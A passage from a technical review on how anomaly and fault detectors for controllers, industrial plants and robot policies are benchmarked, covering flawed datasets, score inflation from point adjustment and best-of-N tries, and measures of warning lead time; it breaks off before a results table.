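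In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues chose fault sizes from their measured effect on the data before running any detector, which guards against picking sizes that favor a particular detector. They excluded a fault from an environment if, for example, a higher setting did not reliably produce a larger effect. Late readings and the action-dependent fault were each excluded from four of the six environments. Only sensor noise, sensor dropout, a jump to a new range, and a stuck actuator passed in all six, so the headline averages lean toward faults that move the data far from normal.

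Even so, the detectors' scores differed much more at the weakest settings than at the strongest. The researchers' own detector, ACTI, learns to predict the next state from the current one and the current state from the next. It then scores how far the comparison between the two predictions differs from its usual value at that step. At the weakest of five settings, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780. At the strongest settings, the gap between ACTI and the others shrank to 0.01 or 0.02. A table of results on large faults would therefore not show differences that matter for detecting a slow leak.

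ACTI is also an example of how tuning for AUROC can delay warnings. Averaging its score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at the middle fault size, but lengthened the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Four extra steps hardly matter for a controller that acts many times a second, but with a reading every 30 seconds they leave a crew two minutes less to respond.

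### From one control task to another

The follow-up used two simple tasks (the lander and a swinging two-link arm), three simulated walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. Breakout is the closest thing to an image test in this literature. Its controller sees the screen as 1,600 black-or-white pixels, which the follow-up converted into 128 numbers with a fixed random formula before giving them to the detectors.

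Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between AUROC on Breakout and mean AUROC on the other five tasks is about 0.79. Much of this correlation comes from detectors at the extremes. The researchers' own ACTI and its closest variants lead nearly everywhere, and three weak detectors (Lyapunov divergence, CUSUM and state frequency) trail on both measures. Without those three and the four detectors the researchers introduced, the correlation among the remaining eight is about 0.26. Among these eight, PEDM ranks first on the other tasks and fifth on Breakout, and rolling-window statistics have the opposite ranks. In the image benchmarks, a few weak detectors also produced most of the agreement between near and far scores.

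Detector rankings can also differ between two tasks that don't use pixels. Rolling-window statistics ranked fourth of fifteen on the lander, with an AUROC of 0.913, and eleventh on the two-link arm, with 0.698. The arm swings constantly in normal operation, so a window of normal readings may already contain most of the variation that a fault would add. This explanation is a guess, as the study doesn't test it.

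These results are more solid than the lander study's because they come from ten separately trained controllers for each task, while the lander study used one. But the controllers are still simulated, the same laboratory chose all the faults, and the detectors received fixed sets of clean runs from the same simulator. The tests therefore don't include the unprogrammed changes that occur in real equipment.

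### From a simulator to a real plant

Three industrial studies from 2026 test detectors on process data from physical equipment. They show how detectors score on real sensor data, but not how a trained policy steers a plant into unfamiliar states, because none of them has a learned controller in the loop.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on two processes. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 53 data channels that has been a standard test for nearly three decades. The other is a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Blakely added simulated attacks to normal recordings from both and measured the share of disturbed readings each detector flagged when limited to flagging 0.1% of normal ones. At one reading every 30 seconds, that limit allows about three false alarms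 a day, compared with about 29 at a 1% limit.

The four families of detectors are classical, neural, dependency and causal. The classical detectors are statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in the sensor data and scores readings by how poorly they fit those patterns. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a forecasting network. The dependency and causal detectors learn which channels normally influence each other. The table gives each family's best detection rate at the second of four severity levels, first in the simulator and then on the real loop.

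| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Linked channels shifted together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
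| Sensors growing noisier | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |

In a seventh disturbance, an attacker replays old readings in place of live ones, and no family caught it on either process. With this disturbance included, the neural family's average falls from 0.49 on the simulator to 0.04 on the sodium loop. The classical family does much better on both processes, but its score on the flow oscillation drops from 1.00 to 0.06. Only the classical family reliably catches the sensor drift on the real loop, although the simulator results suggest that any of the four families would.

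The detectors' order carried over better than their rates. Blakely measured the agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of detector pairs that keep their order across the two processes minus the share that reverse, corrected for ties. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. By AUROC the coefficient was 0.564, which corresponds to 43 of the 55 pairs among the 11 detectors keeping their order and 12 reversing. At the 0.1% false-positive rate it was 0.539, with about 22% of pairs reversed. Someone who used simulator results to choose between two detectors would pick the wrong one for the loop roughly one time in five.

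The ranking by AUROC thus carried over about as well as the ranking at a realistic operating point. However, Blakely compared each metric with the same metric on other data. An operator using a published table has to predict the detection rate on one dataset from the AUROC on another, and the agreement there could easily be worse.

The estimates are also imprecise. Resampling the disturbances gives a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.67 for the coefficient at the 0.1% rate, and at a 5% rate the interval includes zero. Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one, because the significance depends on how one pools the results. The two processes differ in other ways besides one being simulated and the other real, so the study can't show how much of the fall in detection rates is due to the simulator.

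Blakely ranked the detectors separately for each disturbance. Rankings for different disturbances on the same plant agreed less (a median coefficient of 0.42 on the loop and 0.48 on the simulator) than rankings for the same disturbance across the two plants (0.60). The type of disturbance seems to matter more than the plant. Krumpl and colleagues found something similar for images, where the kind of novelty explained more of the variation in AUROC than anything else they measured.

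One of Blakely's detectors shows why. It looks for change points by scoring how fast each channel changes, and it had an AUROC of 1.000 on four of the disturbances in the loop. Its AUROC was 0.500 when an attacker shifted a channel by a constant amount, because the shift leaves the differences between successive readings the same. When sensors froze at a fixed value it did worse than chance, at about 0.44, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. Principal component analysis, which looks at levels, separated the frozen sensors perfectly. An average over all disturbances would hide this, and two mediocre detectors that measure different things may be a better choice than the two at the top of a table.

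### Real faults on pilot plants

Blakely's disturbances were artificial on both sides of the comparison. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) used faults that arose in small distillation plants or that the operators caused deliberately, including clogging, overheating, failed instruments and operator mistakes. The plant data come from the same effort as *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of chemical process recordings that also includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. The researchers tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, and compared three plant datasets with the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

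They scored the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and by the area under the precision–recall curve, using versions of both that compare stretches of time instead of single readings. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plants. The average area was 0.906 on the simulator and 0.361 on the plants. No method scored above 0.718 on F1 or 0.597 on the area for any plant dataset.

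The plant scores look even worse when compared with an alarm that is always on. Faults make up 25%, 41% and 36% of the test readings in the three plant datasets. The alarm would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to those shares, so its ordinary F1 would be 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53. The average method scored 0.43, 0.54 and 0.63. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers used the time-stretch version of F1, but on the second dataset the average method was probably no better than leaving the alarm on. A detector with no skill would also have a precision–recall area about equal to the share of faulty readings, which averages 0.34 across the three datasets. For the same reason, the simulator's high scores may partly reflect how common faulty readings are in its test runs, where a fault persists once it starts.

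Hartung and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop. Faults on the simulator begin as sudden steps, while those on the plants develop over tens of minutes. The sensors on the plants are 5 to 20 times noisier. The plants' automatic controllers also counteract faults, which keeps the temperature or level where it should be, so the evidence appears in the valve positions and heating power. This last explanation matters most for learned controllers, because a good controller masks the early signs of trouble from any detector that monitors only the controlled variables. A detector that also reads the controller's commands has a better chance of picking them up.

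Rankings also changed between the simulator and the plants. In 2023, Hartung, Franks and colleagues tested deep-learning detectors on the simulator alone and called reconstruction methods the methods of choice. On the plants, a prediction network had the best F1 on two datasets, and autoencoder variants had the best F1 on the third. Methods that combine several approaches had the highest average F1. Reconstruction methods ranked first among the deep-learning groups only on area under the precision–recall curve.

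Hartung and colleagues also disagree with Blakely about whether neural or classical detectors are better. On the pilot plants, the best deep-learning method had a higher F1 than the best classical one on all three datasets (0.624 against 0.588 on the second, for example). On Blakely's sodium loop, the neural detectors were the weakest. Blakely suspects that neural detectors would do better on plants that often start up, shut down or change products, but that can't explain the disagreement, because Hartung and colleagues also removed startup and shutdown from their data. Tuning is a likelier cause. Hartung and colleagues selected settings for each method on each dataset, while Blakely used one untuned configuration for both processes. The two studies also used different faults and measures. There is little support for a general claim that either neural or classical detectors work better on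 real plants.

### A good ranking with a broken threshold

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests five published detectors on datasets with labeled attacks from three industrial testbeds: a water treatment plant (SWaT), a water distribution network (WADI) and a partly simulated industrial system (HAI). Each detector produces a residual, the gap between expected and actual readings, and the researchers turned every residual into a score with the same version of the Mahalanobis distance. Each detector's AUROC depended heavily on the testbed.

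| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.675 | 0.865 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.458 | 0.897 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.838 |
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.450 | 0.889 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.583 | 0.907 |

TranAD ranks last on SWaT and first on HAI, and NSIBF ranks first on WADI and last on HAI. The rank correlation is 0.3 between SWaT and WADI, and negative for the other two pairs of datasets. With only five detectors, the exact correlations are unreliable, but nobody could have used the scores on one dataset to choose a detector for another.

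Four of the five detectors raised far too many false alarms on SWaT. Shi and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal training data, which should flag about 1% of later normal readings. GDN, FuSAGNet, NSIBF and TranAD flagged 78% to 80% of them, though three of those four had an AUROC above 0.8. At that rate, the pump station would have about 2,300 flagged readings on a normal day.

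The plant's normal behavior changed between the training recording and the test, which raised nearly all the scores. GDN's scores for normal readings rose to about ten thousand times their nominal level during the test. AUROC measures only how often attack readings score higher than normal ones, and GDN's attack readings mostly still did. GeCo, which derives its process model automatically from normal operation, flagged only 1.3% of normal readings on the same data.

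A smaller version of the problem appeared on HAI, where normal behavior had hardly changed. The researchers kept GDN's residuals fixed and compared its usual scoring rule with their own. Their rule had the higher AUROC (0.890 against 0.842) and, at a matched false-positive rate of 1%, caught 67% of attack readings against 43%. They then used only normal data to set both thresholds in advance, allowing 0.5% false positives. The usual rule produced 0.51%, but their rule produced 2.19%. At the pump station, those rates would mean about 15 and 63 falsely flagged readings a day.

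Recalculating the threshold from recent data helps in some cases. On SWaT it cut NSIBF's false-positive rate from around 80% to 3.3%, while still catching 71% of attack readings. For GDN the same change left a false-positive rate of 10.4% and caught only 16% of attack readings. Refitting GDN's model of normal behavior every hour worked better, with a false-positive rate of 1.3% and 35% of attack readings caught. But refitting raised the AUROC in only four of the fifteen combinations of detector and testbed. One attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, long enough for a detector that keeps learning from recent data to start treating it as normal.

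## Checking that a score on time-series data was not earned by luck or by the clock

The sodium-loop, distillation and water-testbed studies belong to a field called time-series anomaly detection, which looks for stretches of a sensor recording that differ from normal. Unlike image suites, its test data have readings in time order and faults with a beginning and an end. But many of the field's standard recordings are so easy or so badly labeled that a good result on them means little, and some of its standard scores are high even for random numbers.

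### Four flaws in the recordings

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four flaws across the most cited collections: those from Yahoo, NASA and Numenta, and a set of server recordings called SMD.

Wu and Keogh call a recording trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code can find its anomalies, for example by flagging any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. By this test, 316 of Yahoo's 367 recordings (86%) were trivial. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings separately for each recording, so no single rule would do as well in use. Even so, a high score on a trivial recording is no evidence that a large neural network was needed.

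Another flaw in some benchmarks is an unrealistic density of anomalies. In three NASA recordings, a single continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. High density also makes scores harder to interpret, as Wu and Keogh show with a hypothetical pump that weakens further each midnight for ten days. If one detector finds only the first night's anomaly and another finds only the last, each has found one in ten, but the early detection prevents ten bad batches and the late one prevents one.

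Wrong labels are hard to spot in a table of results. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labeled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. The anomaly labeled as the marathon was actually caused by the clock change on the same day. Wu and Keogh also found at least seven unlabeled events that were just as unusual, including Independence Day and a street protest. A detector that flagged these events would be marked as raising false alarms.

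Many of the anomalies in Yahoo's data lie near the end of the recording, probably because recording often stops when a system fails. A rule that always flags the last reading therefore has a good chance of being right. Test runs of a learned controller can easily have the same flaw, since a run often ends when the controller fails.

Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR archive, has 250 recordings with exactly one anomaly each, so a detector only has to pick the most suspicious location. Each answer is either right or wrong, which avoids most arguments about scoring but doesn't measure false alarms. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) object that real recordings usually have several anomalies and that the UCR labels miss some of the less obvious ones. Their own collection, TSB-AD, has 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets. Four people checked the recordings for wrong labels,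 implausibly dense anomalies and anomalies bunched at the end. Liu and Paparrizos deliberately kept trivial recordings because sophisticated detectors sometimes fail on those too.

TSB-AD is cleaner than the older collections but still has data-quality problems. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) left out four parts of TSB-AD, including Numenta and Yahoo, for this reason. TSB-AD also favors anomalies that existing detectors can find, because when Liu and Paparrizos split multi-sensor recordings into single channels, they kept the channels on which existing detectors scored best. The far-OOD sets for ImageNet have a similar bias.

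### Point adjustment on ten readings

Suppose a recording has ten readings and a fault covers readings 5 to 9. A detector flags readings 2 and 8. One of its two flags is right, so precision is 0.5, and it caught one of the five faulty readings, so recall is 0.2. The F1 score is 0.29.

Before scoring, point adjustment marks every reading of a fault as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of them. The flags are now 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Precision rises to 5/6, recall to 1, and F1 to 0.91. The method dates from 2018. Its rationale is that one alert during a fault is enough to send somebody to look, which is a fair description of what an operator needs. But one lucky flag earns credit for the whole fault, while a false flag still counts as only one wrong reading, and this imbalance grows with the length of the fault.

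Now give every reading a random number between 0 and 1, and flag those above 0.99. Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, give the recall of such a detector after point adjustment:

recall = 1 − θᴺ

Here θ is the threshold and N is the number of readings in the fault. With θ = 0.99 and N = 500, recall is 0.993. If faults make up 5,000 of 100,000 readings, the random detector is credited with about 4,970 of them and raises about 950 false flags, for an F1 of 0.91. Without the adjustment, it catches about 50 faulty readings, for an F1 of 0.02.

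In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues tried this on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. On SWaT and WADI, two of the testbeds that Shi and colleagues used, random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.969 and 0.965, while the best of seven published detectors reached 0.935 and 0.855. Without the adjustment, the random scores fell to 0.216 and 0.109, almost exactly what an alarm that is always on would get. On SMD, where faults average only 90 readings, three of the seven detectors beat the random score.

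Researchers still report the measure. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) lists point-adjusted F1 among three widely adopted metrics, while acknowledging that it can overestimate performance.

Two variants of point adjustment restrict when it applies. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts the flags for a fault only if the detector flagged more than K% of the fault's readings. The k-delay adjustment, which Si, Li and colleagues (2024) include in *TimeSeriesBench*, counts a fault as detected only if the detector flags it within k readings of its start. The table applies each rule to four sets of flags on the ten-reading example, with K at 30 and k at 3.

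| Readings flagged | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted | PA%K | k-delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 8 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 only | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PA%K removes the random detector's advantage, but it can rank a late alarm above an early one, which is the wrong order for an operator. A single alarm at the start of the fault scores 0.33, while two alarms near its end score 1.00. Gim and Min found the same ordering on a toy series, where the early alarm scored 0.22 and the late one 0.93. Their own variant reduces the credit for a fault with each reading that passes before the first alarm. With their faster rate of reduction, the early alarm scores 0.93 and the late one 0.35.

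Definitions of PA%K also differ. When a detector flags less than K% of a fault, Kim and colleagues leave the flags as they are, but *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) deletes them, which would turn the 0.33 into 0. Two papers can therefore report different PA%K scores for the same output.

k-delay adjustment is closer to what an operator wants, and it has three weaknesses. It needs labels that begin exactly when the fault does, and Si and colleagues treat their k-delay results as supplementary because many datasets lack such labels. It also uses the same k for every fault, although a burst main leaves minutes and a slow leak may leave hours. And luck comes back when k is large. At the pump station, the last useful alarm came 40 minutes after the break, or 80 readings. A random detector that flags 1% of readings would raise an alarm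 within 80 readings 55% of the time.

### Replacement scores and the best of N tries

Other researchers dropped the adjustment and designed new scores, including Affiliation-F1, VUS-ROC, and VUS-PR. Affiliation-F1 pairs the detector's alarms with the labeled faults and scores how close in time they are, so an alarm near a fault gets some credit even if it falls outside the labeled fault. The VUS (volume under the surface) scores add a buffer of partial credit on both sides of each labeled fault, then compute the area under the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) or the precision–recall curve (VUS-PR) for many buffer widths.

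According to *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), VUS is limited by its use of the same buffer widths for every anomaly and by its computing time, which was 7 hours and 38 minutes for 32 detectors on TSB-AD's 870 single-sensor recordings.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could do well on these scores. Lyu made 41 attempts on each of the 250 UCR recordings: ten with independent random numbers, ten with a random walk (a value that drifts by small random steps), ten with a single spike at a random place, ten with regular spikes, and one with a constant. Lyu compared these with six real detectors, such as principal component analysis, and counted a recording as inflated if the best of N no-skill attempts reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score.

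| Score | Median of one random attempt | Inflated, N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Ordinary AUROC | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a single attempt, all of these scores mostly hold up. With ten attempts and only the best one reported, random numbers score nearly as well as a real detector on a quarter of the recordings by AUROC, and on well over half by affiliation-F1. At N = 41, 131 recordings had an inflated VUS-ROC but not an inflated VUS-PR, and no recording had only VUS-PR inflated.

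A random walk can earn a high AUROC by luck because each recording has only one fault. Suppose the walk drifts so slowly that the whole fault gets about the same score. The AUROC is then the share of normal readings that happen to score lower, which could be almost anything between 0 and 1. About one attempt in ten will exceed 0.9, and the best of ten attempts will do so about two times in three. Precision stays low even then, because if the fault scores higher than 90% of normal readings, the other 10% still score above it. The fault in a typical UCR recording covers 0.34% of the readings, so a threshold low enough to catch it gives a precision of about 3%. Lyu found the same pattern in the best of 41 random-walk attempts, which had a median AUROC of 0.90 and a median precision–recall area of 0.03, compared with 0.99 and 0.51 for the best real detector.

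Affiliation-F1 is inflated mainly because it is lenient about timing. A detector whose alarms were misplaced by four times the anomaly's length still scored almost as well as the best real detector. For a two-hour pump fault, its alarms would be eight hours off. VUS-PR tolerated a shift of only half the anomaly's length.

Lyu repeated the test on five more benchmarks. The table gives the share of inflated recordings at N = 41 for four of them. The fifth, PSM, has only one recording, which is too few to estimate a share.

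| Benchmark | Recordings | Median share of anomalous readings | Affiliation-F1 | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMAP (NASA) | 40 | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% |
| SMD (servers) | 28 | 3.3% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| MSL (NASA) | 22 | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 9% |
| NAB (Numenta) | 52 | 10.0% | 60% | 62% | 25% |

At N = 1, each score was inflated on at most about 12% of the recordings in any benchmark. SMD shows little inflation at any N, which Lyu attributes to the real detectors performing well on it. Precision–recall measures are less prone to inflation, except on NAB, so VUS-PR is safer than VUS-ROC but can still be inflated.

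It is less clear how far this applies to published results. Lyu argues that a researcher who reports the best of N training runs of a real detector would gain at least as much from picking the best as the random attempts did. That seems too strong, since ten trained copies of a detector usually resemble each other far more than ten random walks do. Lyu also picked the best attempt separately for each recording, while a researcher who picks one run for a whole benchmark would see much of the luck average out. But an evaluator at a pump station may have one long recording with two or three faults, which is close to Lyu's test.

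### What a score should reward

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, approach the problem from the other end. They wrote down nine criteria for a score on yes-or-no alarms and proved which existing scores meet them. In plain words, the score should rise when the detector

- catches a fault that it would otherwise have missed,
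- flags more of a fault's readings without raising more separate alarms,
- raises its first alarm in a fault sooner,
- moves some of its flags earlier within a fault.

It should fall when the detector

- raises another alarm for a fault it has already reported,
- flags more normal readings, with the same number of false alarms,
- raises more false alarms, even if they cover fewer readings in total,
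- raises a false alarm in a clean stretch, even if it covers a fault better in return.

The ninth criterion is that the score should not change when a false alarm moves to a different moment within the same normal stretch.

None of the 37 scores checked meets all nine criteria. No score consistently falls when the number of false alarms goes up, or when a detector repeats an alarm during a fault. Affiliation-F1 meets none of the criteria. F1 with k-delay adjustment meets only the ninth, partly because any alarm within the k readings earns the same credit. The Numenta benchmark's score is among the few that always rise when the first alarm comes earlier. VUS is not in the list because it uses a detector's raw scores instead of its alarms.

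Wagner and colleagues then built a score, LARM, that meets all nine:

LARM = average over faults of (1 + α) / 2ᵃ − 2 × (number of false alarms) − (a smaller penalty for falsely flagged readings)

In this formula, a is the number of separate alarms within the fault, and a missed fault contributes 0. The term α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the flags come early. With the default settings, the four rows of the ten-reading table score −1.47, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.94 from top to bottom, and a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0. This is the first measure here to rank the prompt single alarm above the late pair and put the lucky guess at the bottom.

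It also penalizes false alarms very heavily. Catching all the faults adds less than 1 point in total and each false alarm subtracts 2, so a detector that catches every fault but raises one false alarm in a year scores below one that is switched off. A second version, ALARM, lets the evaluator set how many false alarms one caught fault is worth, with two as the default. The default timing term is a poor fit for slow processes, because each reading counts half as much as the one before. With a reading every 30 seconds, alarms after ten minutes and after an hour get practically the same score.

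The criteria also depend on the labels being correct. On the taxi recording, a detector that flagged the unlabeled street protest would lose 2 points. Before using LARM or ALARM, an evaluator should therefore inspect the highest-scoring false alarms by eye.

### Six checks to run first

Each of these runs through the same code, threshold rule and test data as the detector under evaluation, and most take a few minutes.

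- *Random score.* Use independent random numbers and also a random walk, because the walk inflated most of Lyu's measures more and the independent numbers inflated affiliation-F1 more. Repeat each a few hundred times. The detector's result should be higher than nearly all of them, and the spread shows how much a result on so few faults can owe to luck.
- *Constant score.* A detector that gives every reading the same score should get the no-skill values: an AUROC of 0.5, a precision–recall area equal to p, the share of faulty readings, and a plain F1 of 2p/(1 + p) when its alarm is always on. Any other result points to a problem in the code or the measure. Lyu found one in range-AUC-PR, a relative of VUS-PR, on which a constant was the most effective of the no-skill outputs and the best of them matched the real detectors.
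- *Elapsed-time score.* Use the number of steps since the start of the run as the score. In OOD-RL-Bench, every fault starts at step 166, so counting steps separates the readings before and after onset perfectly without looking at a sensor.
- *Same-time clean comparison.* Compare each faulty step with the same step of a clean run, as Mittag and colleagues do. The elapsed-time score then falls to 0.5, since both runs are equally old. Nobody has a clean copy of a real plant's bad day, so the nearest substitute is the same hour on normal days with similar weather and demand.
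- *Simple limit alarm.* Use the plant's existing high and low limits, or the distance of the readings from their normal average, at the same false-alarm rate as the detector. Kim and colleagues used the size of the normalized readings as a score and got a plain F1 of 0.781 on SWaT. Of the seven published detectors, GDN beat this baseline on four of five datasets, and none of the others beat it on more than one. On TSB-AD's single-sensor recordings, the best of 40 detectors was principal component analysis on short windows. Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, likewise report that large networks have often failed to beat simpler methods clearly under stricter scoring.
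- *Single declared run.* Fix the random seed, the settings and the threshold before looking at the test labels, and if there are several runs, report all of them and their number. Published practice is often looser. The main test protocol in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) tries many thresholds and keeps the best result for each measure that needs one, with the same treatment for every method. *DQE* (2026) describes choosing the best threshold separately for each model and each recording as common practice, which no operator can copy.

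## Measuring how early a warning comes

If a detector beats random numbers, an elapsed-time score and a plain limit alarm, its score responds to faults. To measure how much warning it gives, an evaluator needs to know when each fault began (o), when the detector first raised an alarm (a) and when the failure occurred (f). For the cracked water main, these times are 02:00, 02:15 and 03:00.

### Delay, lead time and timely detection rate

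The two durations defined earlier are differences between these times:

detection delay D = a − o

warning lead time L = f − a

The detection delay and the lead time add up to f − o, the time the fault takes to become a failure (60 minutes for the main), which no detector can change. A detector that always raises its alarm 15 minutes after the onset would give no warning of a burst that empties the tank in 10 minutes.

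The timely detection rate brings in the response time r. Over N failures,

timely detection rate = (number of failures with o ≤ a ≤ f − r) / N

A crew that needs 20 minutes can save the tank if the alarm comes between 02:00 and 02:40. N includes failures that had no alarm.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which trains a monitor on the internal signals of a robot policy, uses a weaker condition, requiring only that detection come no later than the failure. This is the same formula with r = 0, so an alarm in the same step that a cup leaves the gripper would meet the condition.

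Response times differ between sites and faults, so it makes sense to report the rate for several values of r. Suppose a pump station has ten failures, five each from slow leaks and burst mains. Detector A warns of each leak 180 minutes ahead and misses every burst. Detector B warns of each leak 150 minutes ahead and of each burst 25 minutes ahead.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
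| Mean lead time over detected failures | 180 min | 87.5 min |
| Mean lead time, counting a missed failure as 0 | 90 min | 87.5 min |
| Timely detection rate, r = 20 min | 50% | 100% |
| Timely detection rate, r = 30 min | 50% | 50% |
| Timely detection rate, r = 160 min | 50% | 0% |

The mean over detected failures makes A look twice as good as B because it leaves out the bursts A missed. If B missed the bursts too, its mean would rise from 87.5 to 150 minutes. Counting missed failures as zero lead time removes most but not all of A's advantage, because A's longer warnings of leaks offset its missed bursts. The timely detection rate is higher for B if the crew needs 20 minutes of warning and higher for A if it needs 160.

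### Signed lead and time saved

Real monitors show the same effect. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for robot arms that combines a detector for camera images with a predictor of where the robot's next moves will lead. In a supplementary analysis, they subtracted the time of each monitor's first alarm from the annotated onset of the failure and divided the result by the length of the run, so a positive value means that the alarm came before the onset. In the notation above, this signed lead is the detection delay with its sign reversed, averaged over only the failures that the monitor caught.

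The table gives results for one robot policy, OpenVLA, on 75 failed and 75 successful runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the paper's figures for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged.

| Monitor | Failures caught, of 75 | Mean signed lead, as a share of the run | Successful runs with a false alarm |
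| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE-LSTM | 12.3 | +0.100 | 11% |
| ReAP | 60.9 | +0.081 | 27% |
| SAFE-MLP | 36.7 | −0.050 | 12% |
| LogpZO | 22.7 | −0.074 | 24% |
| RND | 49.9 | −0.138 | 24% |
| FIPER | 51.3 | −0.487 | 7% |

SAFE-LSTM had the longest mean lead but caught about one failure in six. Its lead also varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 0.130) that it may have no real lead. FIPER had the best balanced accuracy of the six, 0.808, but its alarms came almost half a run after the onset.

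A monitor can also get a long lead by raising alarms on most runs. On a second policy, π0, the monitor Diff-DAgger caught 59.4 of 60 failures, on average 0.120 of a run before the onset, the best figures in the comparison. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.531, which implies that it also raised an alarm on about 93% of the successful runs. False alarms probably explain part of ReAP's lead on OpenVLA too, since a monitor that raises an alarm on 27% of successful runs will sometimes raise one early in a failed run for reasons unrelated to the failure.

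A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labeled the onsets by looking at frames 25 steps apart and then at more closely spaced frames around its first estimate. Liu, Qing and colleagues call these labels approximate. ReAP's lead is about 43 steps in a run of 535, so a systematic labeling error of that size would eliminate it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Control as Optimization*, use a measure called time saved. Their robot controller, GeCO (unrelated to the GeCo detector tested on the water testbeds), starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of moves. In familiar situations the corrections shrink to almost nothing. If they are still large at the end, the situation is probably unfamiliar, so the size of the last correction serves as a novelty score. The researchers trained the controller on ten tasks and tested it on ten others with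 unfamiliar layouts. An alarm ended the episode, and

time saved = 1 − (time of first alarm / full length of the episode)

averaged over the unfamiliar episodes. GeCO's score had an AUROC of 0.93 and saved 44.3% of the time. A baseline built on the training loss had an AUROC of 0.53 and saved 10.3%. With a different rule for smoothing the corrections, GeCO had the same AUROC but saved 42.4%.

This agreement between AUROC and earliness is little evidence that AUROC can help choose among good detectors, because the baseline was close to chance. The formula also doesn't include the time of failure. An alarm halfway through an episode scores 50% whether the robot was about to drop something or had been stuck for a while, and an alarm on the first step of every episode would score close to 100%. Time saved measures how much robot time an early stop avoids wasting. It doesn't measure the time left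 before a failure, which a pump operator would need to know to act before the tank runs dry.

### How much lead time the response needs

Two robotics studies from 2026 tested responses to alarms to measure how late an alarm could come and still be useful. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated kitchen robot whose policy commits to 50 moves at a time, at ten moves per second, without looking at the scene again until they are done. If a cup slips in the gripper, the robot continues as if its grip were still firm. CheckVLA predicts what the cameras should see if the moves are working and raises an alarm when the actual images differ too much from the prediction. The policy then rewrites the remaining moves, which takes three steps, or 0.3 seconds.

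The irreversibility time u is the moment after which none of the tested repairs can rescue the task. With d for the time the repair takes to start working, an alarm is timely if

o ≤ a and a + d < u

and the effective lead is u − (a + d), the time to spare once the repair is in place.

For the cracked main, this definition is stricter than counting back from the empty tank. The last useful alarm was at 02:40, assuming that closing the valve at 02:59 is soon enough. If the pumps start drawing air at 02:50, when the tank is nearly empty, then u is 02:50 and a crew that needs 20 minutes must get the alarm before 02:30.

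The researchers varied d while keeping the alarms the same. The table gives the share of disturbed tasks that the robot completed.

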